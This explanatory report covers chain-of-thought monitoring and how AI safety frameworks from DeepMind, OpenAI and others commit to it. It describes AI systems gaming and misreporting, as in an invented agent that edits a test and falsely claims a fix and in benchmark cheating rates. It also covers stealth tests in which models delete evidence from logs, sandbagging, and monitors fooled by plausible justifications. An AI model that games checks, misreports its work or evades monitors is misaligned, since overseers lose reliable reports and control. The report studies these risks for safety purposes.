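# Chain-of-thought monitoring as the named safeguard against deceptive AI reasoning in safety frameworks

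## What is chain-of-thought monitoring, and what is a safety framework?

Chain-of-thought (CoT) monitoring oversees an AI model by reading its chain of thought, the text it writes as it works through a task before answering or acting. A person can do the reading, but usually a second AI model does it and flags signs that the first is misbehaving. A safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer says which dangerous capabilities it watches for in its models and which safeguards it will apply once a model has them. CoT monitoring is the safeguard that developers name most often in these frameworks for models that might deceive their overseers.

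### How a reasoning model works

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model takes in all the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. Writing out intermediate steps helps because the model can use those partial results later, much as a person uses scratch paper.

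A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought (CoT) before its answer. During this training, the model attempts a problem many times. A grader checks each final result, such as whether an answer is correct or a program passes its tests, and the training algorithm makes the token sequences behind successful attempts more likely. In the simplest version of this method, the grader does not assess the reasoning. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) compare the CoT in this set-up to the model's activations, its internal numerical states, in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes. Training shapes both only through their contribution to a good final answer. A CoT can therefore contain things that training discourages in the answer, such as a stated intent to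 misbehave.

This is also why CoT monitoring became a serious option only in late 2024. For some years, people had been getting ordinary chat models to reason in writing by adding "think step by step" to the prompt. But that reasoning was ordinary output, which developers train to look helpful and harmless, so a clean-looking chain was weak evidence of anything. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes large-scale reinforcement learning that teaches the model to think productively in its CoT. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) later explained that this training gives the model a private space where it isn't punished for what it writes, and favours whatever reasoning is most useful for reaching a high-reward answer. Both properties depend on how the developer runs the training.

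### What a monitor reads, and what happens next

*Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study by Guan, Wang and colleagues, tests three monitors that receive different inputs. A CoT-only monitor gets only the model's reasoning. An action-only monitor gets the model's tool calls (the commands it runs, the files it edits), the responses to them and the final answer, but no reasoning. An all-messages monitor gets everything, and the researchers say they generally use this version in practice. So "CoT monitoring" normally means reading the reasoning alongside the actions.

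*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary of a study by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists internal activations and the messages that AI systems send each other as things to monitor, in addition to the CoT and external actions. Activation monitoring, which tries to detect properties of a model's reasoning from its numerical states, matters here mainly as a possible substitute if the CoT stops being informative.

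It also matters whether the monitor reads the developer's raw CoT or the summary shown to outside users. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of oversight mechanisms, OpenAI deliberately shows outside users only summaries of its models' reasoning, as a safety measure. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, point out that a summary may drop the hedging, backtracking and self-correction that a monitor would need, and may make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. They did not test this, but if they are right, a customer reading a summary can monitor the model less well than the developer reading the raw text.

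The monitor returns either a yes-or-no flag or a score for how likely it is that something is wrong. If it returns a score, the developer has to choose the threshold that triggers an alarm. A lower threshold catches more misbehaviour but also interrupts more innocent work. The true positive rate is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of innocent cases that it lets through. Guan and colleagues multiply the two into a single figure called g-mean². A monitor that catches 80% of misbehaviour and clears 95% of innocent work scores 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. One that guesses at random scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores zero because its true negative rate is zero.

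The developer decides what happens after a monitor flags something. Korbak and colleagues mention blocking the response, replacing it with a safer action, or reviewing it in more depth. They note that even a monitor with many false alarms can be useful when the model can easily try again. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that follows an entire working session, can pause it, and alerts the user, who may let the model continue if the alarm was false. Blocking and pausing work only if the monitor runs before the harmful step. A monitor that reviews stored logs a day later can still prompt an investigation.

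### An example: the bug that was never fixed

In this invented example, a company uses a coding agent, a language model that can read and edit files and run programs. A function that calculates invoice totals has a rounding bug, which causes a test to fail. The test is a small program that checks the function's output. A user tells the agent to fix the bug, and the agent does the following.

| Step | Written in the chain of thought | Done by the agent |
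|---|---|---|
| 1 | The test expects 12.50 and the function returns 12.05. I should find where the rounding goes wrong. | Opens the function and the test file |
| 2 | I can't find the cause. If I change the expected value to 12.05, the test will pass. | Edits the expected value in the test file |
| 3 | The user wanted the function repaired. I'll say that it is, and they probably won't check. | Runs the tests, which pass, and reports that it has fixed the bug |

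An action-only monitor sees only the right-hand column. The edit to the test file looks odd, but programmers do correct faulty tests, and nothing in the column rules that out. A careful monitor might still notice that the function itself never changed, though that would be much harder to spot in a job that touches forty files. A CoT monitor also sees the middle column, where the agent has written down both the shortcut and the intention to misreport it.

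Models have shown this behaviour in tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the tests in standard coding benchmarks so that they contradict the written task, and an agent can pass them only by cheating. GPT-5, a 2025 model, cheated on 76% of tasks in one version, despite instructions to stop and report flawed tests. In some cases, a monitor accepted an agent's plausible-sounding justification for a change that contradicted the task.

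A model's CoT does not always reveal its misbehavior. Guan and colleagues print two samples from an impossible coding task they designed. In one, the model considers a trick in its CoT and remarks that it is "arguably cheating". In the other, the CoT shows no sign of anything improper, but the model subverts the tests and tells the user that it has implemented the fix.

### Deception, honest error and misuse

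Deceptive reasoning here means reasoning in which a model plans to mislead its overseers or undermine their control. The third step in the table is a small-scale example. The definition is based on what the reasoning does, whether or not a model has intentions in the way a person does.

An honest mistake or deliberate misuse can produce the same edited test file. The agent might have misread the specification, concluded in good faith that the test was wrong, corrected it and said so. Or the user might have asked the agent to doctor the tests to fool a client, in which case the bad intent is the user's. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, separates mistakes, misuse and misalignment because they need different remedies. Ordinary testing deals with mistakes fairly well. Against misuse, a developer restricts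 access and watches users. Misalignment, the paper's term for a system knowingly causing harm its developer did not intend, calls for treating the model itself as a possible adversary.

Shah and colleagues define misalignment to include more than deception, since a model might cause harm against its developer's wishes without hiding anything. They also say they use "know" in a very broad sense. In practice the boundaries are unclear, and a monitor that reads only actions often can't tell an error from a lie. People argue for reading the CoT largely because they hope it can distinguish the two.

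### Faithfulness and monitorability

Faithfulness is how far the CoT reflects the computation that produced the answer. Monitorability is how well a monitor can tell, from the evidence it gets, whether the model is misbehaving. Unlike faithfulness, it depends on the monitor as well as the model. The common objection that the written reasoning might not be the real reasoning confuses these two properties.

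Guan and colleagues give a simple example of a CoT that is faithful but not monitorable, in which a model reasons faithfully in French but its monitor can't read French. The invoice bug can illustrate the reverse. If a habit picked up in training really drove the agent to edit the test, and it made up the sentence about not finding the cause, then the CoT is unfaithful about the reason. A monitor would still catch the agent, because the CoT says it will change the expected value and claim to have fixed the bug.

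In one of the two case studies by Li and colleagues, models looked for security flaws in code. The researchers found a direction in one model's activations associated with identifying a vulnerability. Suppressing it changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions, which is modest evidence that the stated reasoning was connected to the answer. Yet a panel of three AI judges, which saw the code, the reasoning, the answer and the correct solution, gave that model's analyses exactly the right grade only 42% of the time. Calling every analysis correct would have scored 53%. In the other study, a monitor could tell when a hint attributed to an authority had changed a model's answer, but a rule based only on the final answer did equally well. Seven analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. Neither study proves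 a trace faithful or unfaithful, but together they make it hard to treat a test of one property of a trace as a test of another.

A safeguard depends on monitorability. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) divides this into legibility (whether a human can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains all the reasoning the model needed to produce its output). The French-speaking model fails on legibility, and Guan's model that silently cheats on tests fails on coverage if it needed any reasoning to cheat.

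### What a safety framework contains

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety framework as a developer's plan for assessing and reducing the risks from its AI systems. It applies across the whole organisation and to every frontier system, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Frameworks began as voluntary documents but now also relate to legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) published a separate text explaining how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

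Companies word their frameworks differently, but the logic is much the same. A framework starts from a threat, which is a way a model could contribute to severe harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, has three "Tracked Categories", one of which covers biological and chemical capabilities. For each threat, the developer sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it thinks extra safeguards are needed. Google DeepMind calls this a critical capability level. Evaluations, which are tests run on the model, show whether it has reached the threshold. If it has, the framework calls for particular safeguards, and somebody must then decide whether the company may go on to train, use or release the model.

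A safety framework's entry on deception might list as the threat a model that sabotages the work it does inside the company. The threshold would be the ability to reason about its own oversight well enough to avoid being caught. Evaluators would test for that ability, and if the model had it, the company would run a chain-of-thought monitor on all internal use and a named executive would decide whether that use could continue.

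### What a safety case adds

A framework describes what a developer will do but does not by itself show that those measures are enough. A safety case is meant to show this. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The practice comes from older industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A definition from those industries, quoted in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid".

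Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts. The objective is the standard for what counts as safe enough. In their example, a system poses unacceptable risk if its yearly chance of causing an event that kills at least a thousand people is one in ten million or more. The argument is the reasoning that the system meets the objective, and the evidence (test results, expert reviews, reports from people who tried to break the safeguards) supports the argument. The scope is the model, users and active safeguards the case covers. The developer writes the case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and a board or regulator uses it to decide whether to go ahead. The system is assumed to be unsafe until there is a convincing argument that it is safe. Critics say safety cases can give false assurance, and Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence on whether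 they work, though most practitioners think they do.

A developer can argue that a weak model needs no safeguard because it lacks the ability to cause the harm. Once evaluations can no longer support that claim, the developer has to argue either that the model would not use the ability or that safeguards would stop it. A CoT monitor can be one of several safeguards in this argument, which is how the *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, presents it. The argument can also depend on the monitor, so that the conclusion no longer follows without it.

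## Which safety frameworks name it, and what do they commit to?

Google DeepMind has included CoT monitoring in three successive versions of its safety framework. In February 2025 the company called it an effective mitigation and tied it to a capability threshold, but by April 2026 the framework mentioned it as an example in parentheses. OpenAI's April 2025 framework sets no threshold for deception, yet by late 2026 the company was monitoring its frontier models in most of the settings where they run. Several other large developers also wrote frameworks in 2025 that set no threshold for deceptive reasoning.

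### Google DeepMind in February 2025

Version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, dealt mainly with misuse. Version 2.0, dated 4 February 2025, added a section on "deceptive alignment", which DeepMind defines as the risk that AI systems purposefully undermine human control. DeepMind called the section exploratory and took no position on how likely the risk was.

The section sets two critical capability levels for instrumental reasoning, which is reasoning about the means to reach a goal. Both levels depend on situational awareness and stealth. Situational awareness is the ability to work out and use relevant details of the deployment setting, which could include whether anyone is watching. Stealth is the ability to get around basic oversight mechanisms.

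A model reaches Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 when it has enough of both that, without extra safeguards, DeepMind "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". It reaches Level 2 when DeepMind can't detect or rule out that risk even while monitoring the relevant outputs, including scratchpads (text the model writes for its own use). Level 1 is fairly easy to trigger, at least on paper, because it only requires that DeepMind can't show the model is unable to undermine control.

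At Level 1, DeepMind's safeguard is an automated monitor "to detect illicit use of instrumental reasoning capabilities in a model's chain-of-thought", for use in high-stakes deployments where there is a significant risk of the model undermining human control. In the accompanying text, DeepMind says it believes such a monitor "is an effective mitigation" but reports no test of one. The table of mitigations reads more like an instruction than an option, but earlier in the document DeepMind writes only that automated monitoring "may be applied" to models that meet Level 1.

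For Level 2, DeepMind lists the mitigation as "Future work" and says it is researching approaches. If any model's risks exceed the available safeguards, the framework's general response plan "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold". DeepMind could therefore pause at Level 2, but it doesn't commit to doing so.

The most developed part of the section concerns safety cases. DeepMind writes that developers should make the case that deployment is safe even on the assumption that the model is actively working against human control. It expects the argument to rest on one of two claims:

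- The model is below the threshold, so it is incapable of substantially undermining human control.
- An automated monitoring process is adequate for catching the model's malicious behaviour, and a control evaluation has validated it. A control evaluation is a red-teaming exercise that tests whether the safeguards would hold against a model working against them.

Once neither claim holds, DeepMind deems the model to have reached Level 2. Level 2 is an unusual capability threshold because it depends on the monitor as well as the model, so a company that tested only what the model can do would miss part of the definition. A model could cross the threshold without becoming more capable if its reasoning became harder to read. DeepMind could also, in principle, bring a model back below it by building a better monitor.

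DeepMind's framework sets no pass mark for the control evaluation. A usable one might require the monitor to flag, say, 95% of attempts while interrupting no more than 1% of innocent sessions. The framework lets the people who review the safety case decide what counts as "adequate".

Two further passages limit the commitment. DeepMind writes that its adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones. In announcing the new version, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote more tentatively that "we explore automated monitoring", and added that it did not expect such monitoring to stay sufficient in the long term. The company seems to have regarded CoT monitoring as a temporary safeguard from the start, which makes the blank at Level 2 more important.

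### The September 2025 revision

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 22 September 2025, keeps the definitions of both levels almost word for word but now labels the levels and the mitigation "illustrative". The section is now headed "Misalignment (Exploratory Approach)", and DeepMind describes all of it as "illustrative only".

DeepMind also changed its description of the monitor from "an effective mitigation" in February to "one possible mitigation" in September. The table of mitigations now uses "may be applied", the softer wording from the body of version 2.0, in place of the firmer wording. The scope narrowed from high-stakes deployments to high-stakes *internal* deployments, which DeepMind does not explain. One plausible reason is that a model working inside the company can reach training code and security systems that a customer's chatbot can't,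 though a model acting for an outside customer can also do a good deal of harm.

A less visible edit probably matters more. DeepMind sets risk acceptance criteria for misuse, which are conditions that a model past the threshold must meet before the company releases it, but sets none for misalignment, on the grounds that the levels are exploratory. It also leaves misalignment off the list of domains that its risk assessment covers. The section no longer includes the two safety-case claims or the control evaluation. Under version 3.0, a model could reach Level 1 without the framework requiring any response.

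Some of the lost material reappears in the chapter on machine learning research and development (ML R&D), which covers models that can speed up AI research. A model that reaches one of the chapter's thresholds needs a safety case before external release and before large-scale internal use. For such a model, DeepMind may consider how likely the model itself is to get around the safeguards. It lists "monitoring and escalation" among the measures to develop, but doesn't specify what the monitor should read. Version 3.0's process for these models is fairly firm, but it offers only an illustration of how to handle a model that is good at hiding what it does.

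One change went in the other direction. DeepMind removed the sentence that made its own adoption of the protocols conditional on the rest of the industry, and kept only the statement that safeguards fully protect society when every relevant organisation adopts them.

### The version in force

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is dated 17 April 2026. It was the newest version on the company's *Frontier safety* web page in late July, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, is organised around the framework's categories.

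Version 3.1 adds a second kind of threshold, the tracked capability level, which marks a heightened risk of significant but not severe harm. It sits below the critical level, which marks a heightened risk of severe harm. Version 3.1 also replaces Instrumental Reasoning Levels 1 and 2 with a single tracked level for Stealth and Situational Awareness.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post on the blog frontierrisk, presents the new tier as a way to track some risks earlier, which is only partly true for stealth. The tracked level has the same definition as the old Level 1, except that "discover" replaces "work out". DeepMind attaches a process to this ability for the first time since it made the section illustrative, but the process applies at the same level of ability as before. DeepMind also now classes the ability as "significant", after previously listing it among the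 critical ones.

When a model reaches the tracked level, DeepMind will periodically assess the misalignment risk that remains after its safeguards. These assessments can take into account the model's capabilities, its alignment propensities (how inclined it is to misbehave) and the company's defences. They cover high-risk internal use, which a glossary defines as use that could enable severe threat scenarios. Its examples are building internal security infrastructure and automating AI research. If DeepMind judges the risk from internal deployment unacceptable without additional safeguards, "such as chain-of-thought monitoring on high-risk deployments", it will apply them.

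DeepMind's commitment is firmer than it was in September 2025 but less specific about which safeguards it covers. DeepMind commits to applying additional safeguards when it finds the risk unacceptable, and gives CoT monitoring as one example of what it might apply. The glossary also lists CoT monitoring among the measures that deployment mitigations may include.

To see how the versions differ, suppose Google wants to let a coding agent run experiments on its training systems overnight, and tests show that the agent has enough stealth and situational awareness to meet the definition.

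- Under version 2.0, the agent is at Level 1 in a high-stakes deployment. The named safeguard is a monitor on its CoT, and DeepMind expects a safety case that relies on the monitor to include a control evaluation.
- Under version 3.0, a monitor may be applied. The framework sets no condition for going ahead.
- Under version 3.1, DeepMind must assess the remaining risk and find it acceptable before this use begins. It can do so because its safeguards are good enough, or because it judges the agent "very unlikely to possess the propensities" that harm would require. In the second case no monitor is necessary.

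The new route through propensities weakens the link between the threshold and the monitor. If a developer could reliably measure a model's propensities, it would have little need to read the model's reasoning for signs of deception. The framework doesn't require DeepMind to use evidence from CoT monitoring, though DeepMind might reply that it would do so, along with many other kinds of evidence.

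Version 3.1 has no successor to Level 2. It also drops the "Future work" entry and the earlier versions' statement that additional mitigations "may be warranted" once a model can reason effectively in ways that nobody can monitor. The higher tier now consists of two thresholds for ability in AI research, and DeepMind requires a safety case at both. A model reaches one when it has substantially accelerated AI progress, and the other when it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities. A model whose reasoning had become unreadable, but which had reached neither threshold, would still fall only under the tracked level, which calls for a risk assessment but not a safety case.

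There is a reasonable case for committing to an acceptable level of risk rather than to a particular technique. A policy that prescribes a CoT monitor would be of little use if models stopped reasoning in readable text, whereas a duty to bring the remaining risk to an acceptable level would still apply. DeepMind makes a similar point, writing that it can't always anticipate the right mitigations for models beyond the current frontier and may decide on them when a model reaches the threshold. However, an outside auditor can check whether a company runs a monitor on a particular deployment, but can't easily check whether a risk is "acceptable" when the company concedes that its assessments involve some subjective analysis. The frontierrisk post also points out how much version 3.1 leaves to internal judgment.

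The new clause became relevant with Gemini 4 Argon, the frontier model that Google announced in September 2026. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi quotes Google's report, in which the company says it can't rule out the unmitigated model approaching the Stealth and Situational Awareness level. According to the same review, Google monitors both the model's CoT and its actions, has a dedicated response team, and regards CoT monitoring as one of its most effective techniques. The review also reports Google's statement that it avoids training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal, to keep the reasoning informative.

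On this evidence, Google was doing more in October 2026 than its framework requires. For example, version 3.1 contains nothing like the statement about training, so Google could reverse that practice for its next model without changing the framework.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2, dates from 15 April 2025. Its three Tracked Categories are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and each has a High and a Critical threshold. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's post introducing it, states that a model at High needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and that a model at Critical also needs them during development.

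OpenAI places the abilities closest to deceptive reasoning in its Research Categories, for areas it considered worth studying but not yet ready for the tracked list. These abilities include sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on tests, and undermining safeguards. Because they are not tracked, neither has a High or Critical level of its own, and the framework has no counterpart to DeepMind's stealth threshold. A model could therefore become very good at misleading its overseers without reaching a High or Critical level through that ability alone.

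OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on the company's regulatory obligations, does address the subject. It covers four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), harmful manipulation and loss of control. A deceptive model would naturally fall under loss of control. The European Union's code of practice uses the same four categories, so OpenAI may cover loss of control here as much for legal reasons as for technical ones.

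In August 2026 OpenAI said that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports, as background, that OpenAI's models were approaching or crossing thresholds, many of which dated back to 2023, and that one of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's post that month on its changes has a section headed "Expanding chain-of-thought monitoring". eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes the expanded monitoring as working at the level of individual tokens.

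Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes the new system as starting with probes that look for suspicious patterns in the model's activations. Reviewer models then examine the reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read a full transcript to decide whether a person should step in. OpenAI applies the system to all frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, and to internal use of Codex, its coding agent. Part of what the company discusses under CoT monitoring is therefore activation monitoring, which might keep working if the reasoning text became less informative.

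OpenAI describes its view of the safeguard most fully in *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post from 18 November 2026. It says that effective monitoring depends on monitorability, which it evaluates during training and before deployment. It reports monitoring frontier models "across most internal and external deployment settings", including every internal deployment that uses tools. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before external release. OpenAI also says that it layers its protections to depend less on any single one, and that it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment.

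OpenAI's post goes well beyond DeepMind's clauses in coverage. OpenAI doesn't wait for a model to reach a stealth threshold, and it includes training, which DeepMind's clauses leave out. But most of the post is in the present tense. "We now monitor" describes what the company was doing in November 2026, and a post has no version number or change log that would oblige OpenAI to announce a change. The post also treats monitorability as something to measure and improve, but doesn't set a level below which the company would stop. A rewritten Preparedness Framework would be the natural place to set one.

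### The European code and the other developers

The safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice, published in July 2025, applies to signatories whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk. It requires them to put appropriate safety mitigations in place and lists examples, including transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning, which it classes as an emerging technique. Under training data filtering, it also mentions removing data that might lead a model to write unfaithful chain-of-thought reasoning.

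The code requires a signatory to determine that the systemic risk is acceptable before it goes ahead with development, release or use, but the signatory may choose other techniques to get there. A developer that never looked at its model's reasoning could comply if it had another convincing way of keeping the risk down. At least one developer's framework from August 2025 follows the code's list closely, naming training data filtering, staged model access and chain-of-thought transparency as examples of the safety mitigations it requires. This mention of chain-of-thought mainly repeats the regulator's language, and "transparency" could mean anything from running a monitor on every session to keeping the reasoning visible.

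In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, Anthropic commits to writing an "affirmative case" once a model can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. The case identifies the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explains how Anthropic has reduced them. It may describe monitoring as one of the mitigations, but the policy doesn't specify what the monitor should read, so CoT monitoring could serve as evidence without being required. Version 3, from 2026, is built around published Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which moves even more of the argument into documents that Anthropic writes anew for its current models and plans.

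The other large American developers said even less about deception in their 2025 frameworks. Meta's covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. Amazon's covered weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations and automated AI research. Microsoft's list was similar, but with advanced autonomy instead of automated AI research. All three tracked what a model could help people do or could do by itself, but none set a threshold for a model hiding things from its overseers.

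xAI is the exception, and its approach makes a useful contrast. Its August 2025 framework treats loss of control as a risk in its own right and attaches a number to it: a model should be dishonest in fewer than half of the cases on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model will contradict its own apparent beliefs under pressure. A limit of one half is very lenient. And MASK looks at the model's answers, so a model could pass it while planning something in its reasoning that the benchmark never touches. Still, an outsider can check the result, which isn't true of any of the clauses on CoT monitoring.

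### The documents compared

| Document | Role of CoT monitoring | Threshold | Performance standard | Fallback if monitoring fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 (February 2025) | Named safeguard; evidence in one of two proposed safety cases | Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 | Validation by a control evaluation; no figure | "Future work"; a pause is possible |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) | Illustrative example | Same level, now illustrative | None | "Future work" |
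| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Example of an additional safeguard | Stealth and Situational Awareness tracked level, if the risk is otherwise unacceptable | "Acceptable" remaining risk; no figure | None specific to monitoring |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework version 2 (April 2025) | Not tied to a deception threshold | None for deception | None for deception | None for deception |
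| OpenAI, November 2026 post (a statement of practice) | In use across most settings | None; covers all internal deployments with tools | Monitorability evaluations and a safety review | Other layers, such as sandboxing |
| EU code of practice (July 2025) | Example of an emerging mitigation | Any systemic risk that needs reducing | Acceptable systemic risk | Do not proceed until the risk is acceptable |
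| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | Possible evidence, under "monitoring" in general | Automating an entry-level researcher's work | An affirmative case that risks are at an acceptable level | None specific to monitoring |
| xAI (August 2025) | Not part of the numerical test | Loss of control, judged by dishonesty on MASK | Dishonest in fewer than half of cases | None specific to monitoring |
| Meta, Amazon and Microsoft (2025) | Not tied to a deception threshold | None for deception | None for deception | None for deception |

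The developers' commitments are weakest on performance standards. None of the developers that mention CoT monitoring sets a minimum detection rate, a maximum false alarm rate or a minimum monitorability score. Version 2.0 of DeepMind's framework came closest by specifying aType of test, a control evaluation, but that requirement lasted less than eight months.

### Is it the "default" safeguard?

AI safety writers sometimes call CoT monitoring the default safeguard against deceptive models. That description fits version 2.0 of DeepMind's framework reasonably well, if a default is what applies unless someone argues for an alternative. DeepMind named this one safeguard for a Level 1 model, said that it worked, and had no replacement for it at Level 2.

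The description stopped fitting DeepMind's text in September 2025. Under version 3.1, the default is a risk assessment, and CoT monitoring is the first remedy the company thinks of if the assessment goes badly. Outsiders can still learn something about DeepMind's thinking from this, and the Argon report suggests that Google does use CoT monitoring, but they can't tell from the text what Google has to do.

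Describing chain-of-thought (CoT) monitoring as a default is accurate for OpenAI's practice in late 2026, but not for its April 2025 framework. When an employee gives an OpenAI model tools inside the company, monitoring is automatic. The description is also inaccurate for the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI, whatever those companies may do in practice. The European code lists CoT transparency as one of several options for its signatories.

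In his review of the Argon report, thezvi finds the three leading developers' practical decisions reasonable so far, but complains that "no one is willing to commit to anything". On CoT monitoring, that is slightly too harsh, because DeepMind came close to a commitment in February 2025, but it is fair about what followed. By November 2026, Google and OpenAI had both come to describe CoT monitoring as a working part of their defences, while the framework clause that had been most specific about it had become less specific.

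## What must be true for the commitment to protect anyone?

A developer's promise to monitor a model's reasoning protects people only if every step of the argument behind it holds. Google DeepMind researchers set out most of this argument in 2025, in two parts. The first is that the model isn't good enough at deception to cause severe harm. The second, needed once the first is no longer true, is that the model's written reasoning would reveal an attempt to deceive its overseers.

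### The argument, premise by premise

The inability argument has three premises.

1. The developer oversees the model about as well as it oversees its staff, through measures such as code review and security monitoring.
2. To cause severe harm under that oversight, a misaligned model would need basic situational awareness and the stealth of the most skilled humans.
3. The model lacks at least one of these two abilities.

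If all three are true, the model can't cause severe harm through deception, whatever its goals. The developer therefore doesn't have to prove that the model is aligned, which is harder.

When a model gains both abilities, premise 3 fails and the developer needs the monitoring argument.

4. A model can carry out a difficult plan without getting caught only if it works the plan out in its chain of thought.
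5. Somebody who read that chain of thought could tell that the model was doing something wrong.
6. An automated monitor can make the same judgement about as well as a human reader, across far more text than people could read.
7. The monitor runs wherever the model could do severe harm, and somebody acts on its alarms in time.

DeepMind's researchers call premises 4, 5 and 6 necessity, monitorability and automatability. Premise 7 is about how the developer runs the monitor. A company could have a model with perfectly readable reasoning and an excellent monitor, and still miss an attack because nobody had switched the monitor on for that session.

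The researchers see the inability argument as suited to early models and the monitoring argument as suited to a middle period, after which models might do dangerous reasoning without writing it down. A developer therefore has to know when the inability argument no longer holds. If it finds out late, it will have a model that can deceive people and nobody reading what the model writes. Under DeepMind's framework, tests for stealth and situational awareness are supposed to warn the developer in time.

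### How DeepMind tests for the two abilities

Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind built five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness for *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025). The threats they had in mind were models that sabotage code, sabotage research, or nudge people towards bad decisions.

In a stealth test, the model gets an ordinary job and a forbidden side task, and it has to complete the side task without raising suspicion. In one test, it works as a personal assistant and has to make its user miss an important meeting, knowing that the user can review a log of its actions. This takes four steps, ending with removing the evidence from the log. The models read the email about the meeting and sometimes deleted it, but they almost never managed the other two steps. People who took the same test always completed the first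 three steps and often remembered the fourth.

The situational awareness tests check whether a model detects facts about its own set-up and acts on them without being told to. In one test, a configuration setting limits how much the model can write at a time, and the task requires a longer answer. The model succeeds only if it detects the limit and changes the setting.

Of the May 2025 models, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most capable passed only two of the five stealth tests and two of the eleven situational awareness tests. There were six situational awareness tests that no model ever solved. The models could conceal simple one-step actions and had some success at steering a person towards a bad hiring decision, but they struggled with plans that took several steps. The researchers concluded that these models could not cause severe harm through scheming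 (covertly pursuing goals their developers did not intend), even if they were misaligned.

Models often failed because they didn't notice a limitation or didn't try to change it, which makes the situational awareness result harder to interpret. The researchers attributed these failures to a lack of situational awareness or of curiosity. But a model that could change its settings and didn't try would get the same score as one that couldn't, and only the second model supports an argument from inability.

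Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a later run, from November 2025. Gemini 3 Pro passed three of the eleven situational awareness tests and one of four stealth tests. DeepMind mentions five stealth tests in one passage and four in another, so the stealth score isn't directly comparable with the earlier one. Overall, Gemini 3 Pro scored about the same as the Gemini 2.5 models, with gains on a few situational awareness tests and a much lower score on one stealth test. DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached Instrumental Reasoning Level 1, the framework's threshold for these abilities at the time.

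That conclusion mattered because outside testers had found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google DeepMind's experts accepted that users might occasionally run into deceptive behaviour, but judged severe harm very unlikely because the model was not capable enough at stealth and situational awareness. DeepMind was therefore relying on premise 3, the model's lack of ability, to call it safe.

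By October 2026 DeepMind could rely less confidently on that premise, because it couldn't rule out that Gemini 4 Argon was approaching the newer stealth threshold. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) quotes Google's safety report as describing Argon's monitorability as "more challenging compared to past models", although its reasoning remained legible and informative. If both judgements are right, the monitoring argument became harder to make around the time DeepMind began to need it.

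### How far the inability evidence goes

A low score on sixteen tests doesn't by itself show that a model is incapable of severe harm. For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues (2026) worked for about four person-months to check DeepMind's inference from low scores to inability, using methods from older safety-critical industries. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had published it as research, and they held it to the stricter standard for deployment.

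They found moderate support for the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind designed, but only weak support for the claim a developer needs, that the model lacks such stealth in deployment. Their verdicts on situational awareness were the same. They also pointed out that DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, which would make premise 3 look true when it was false.

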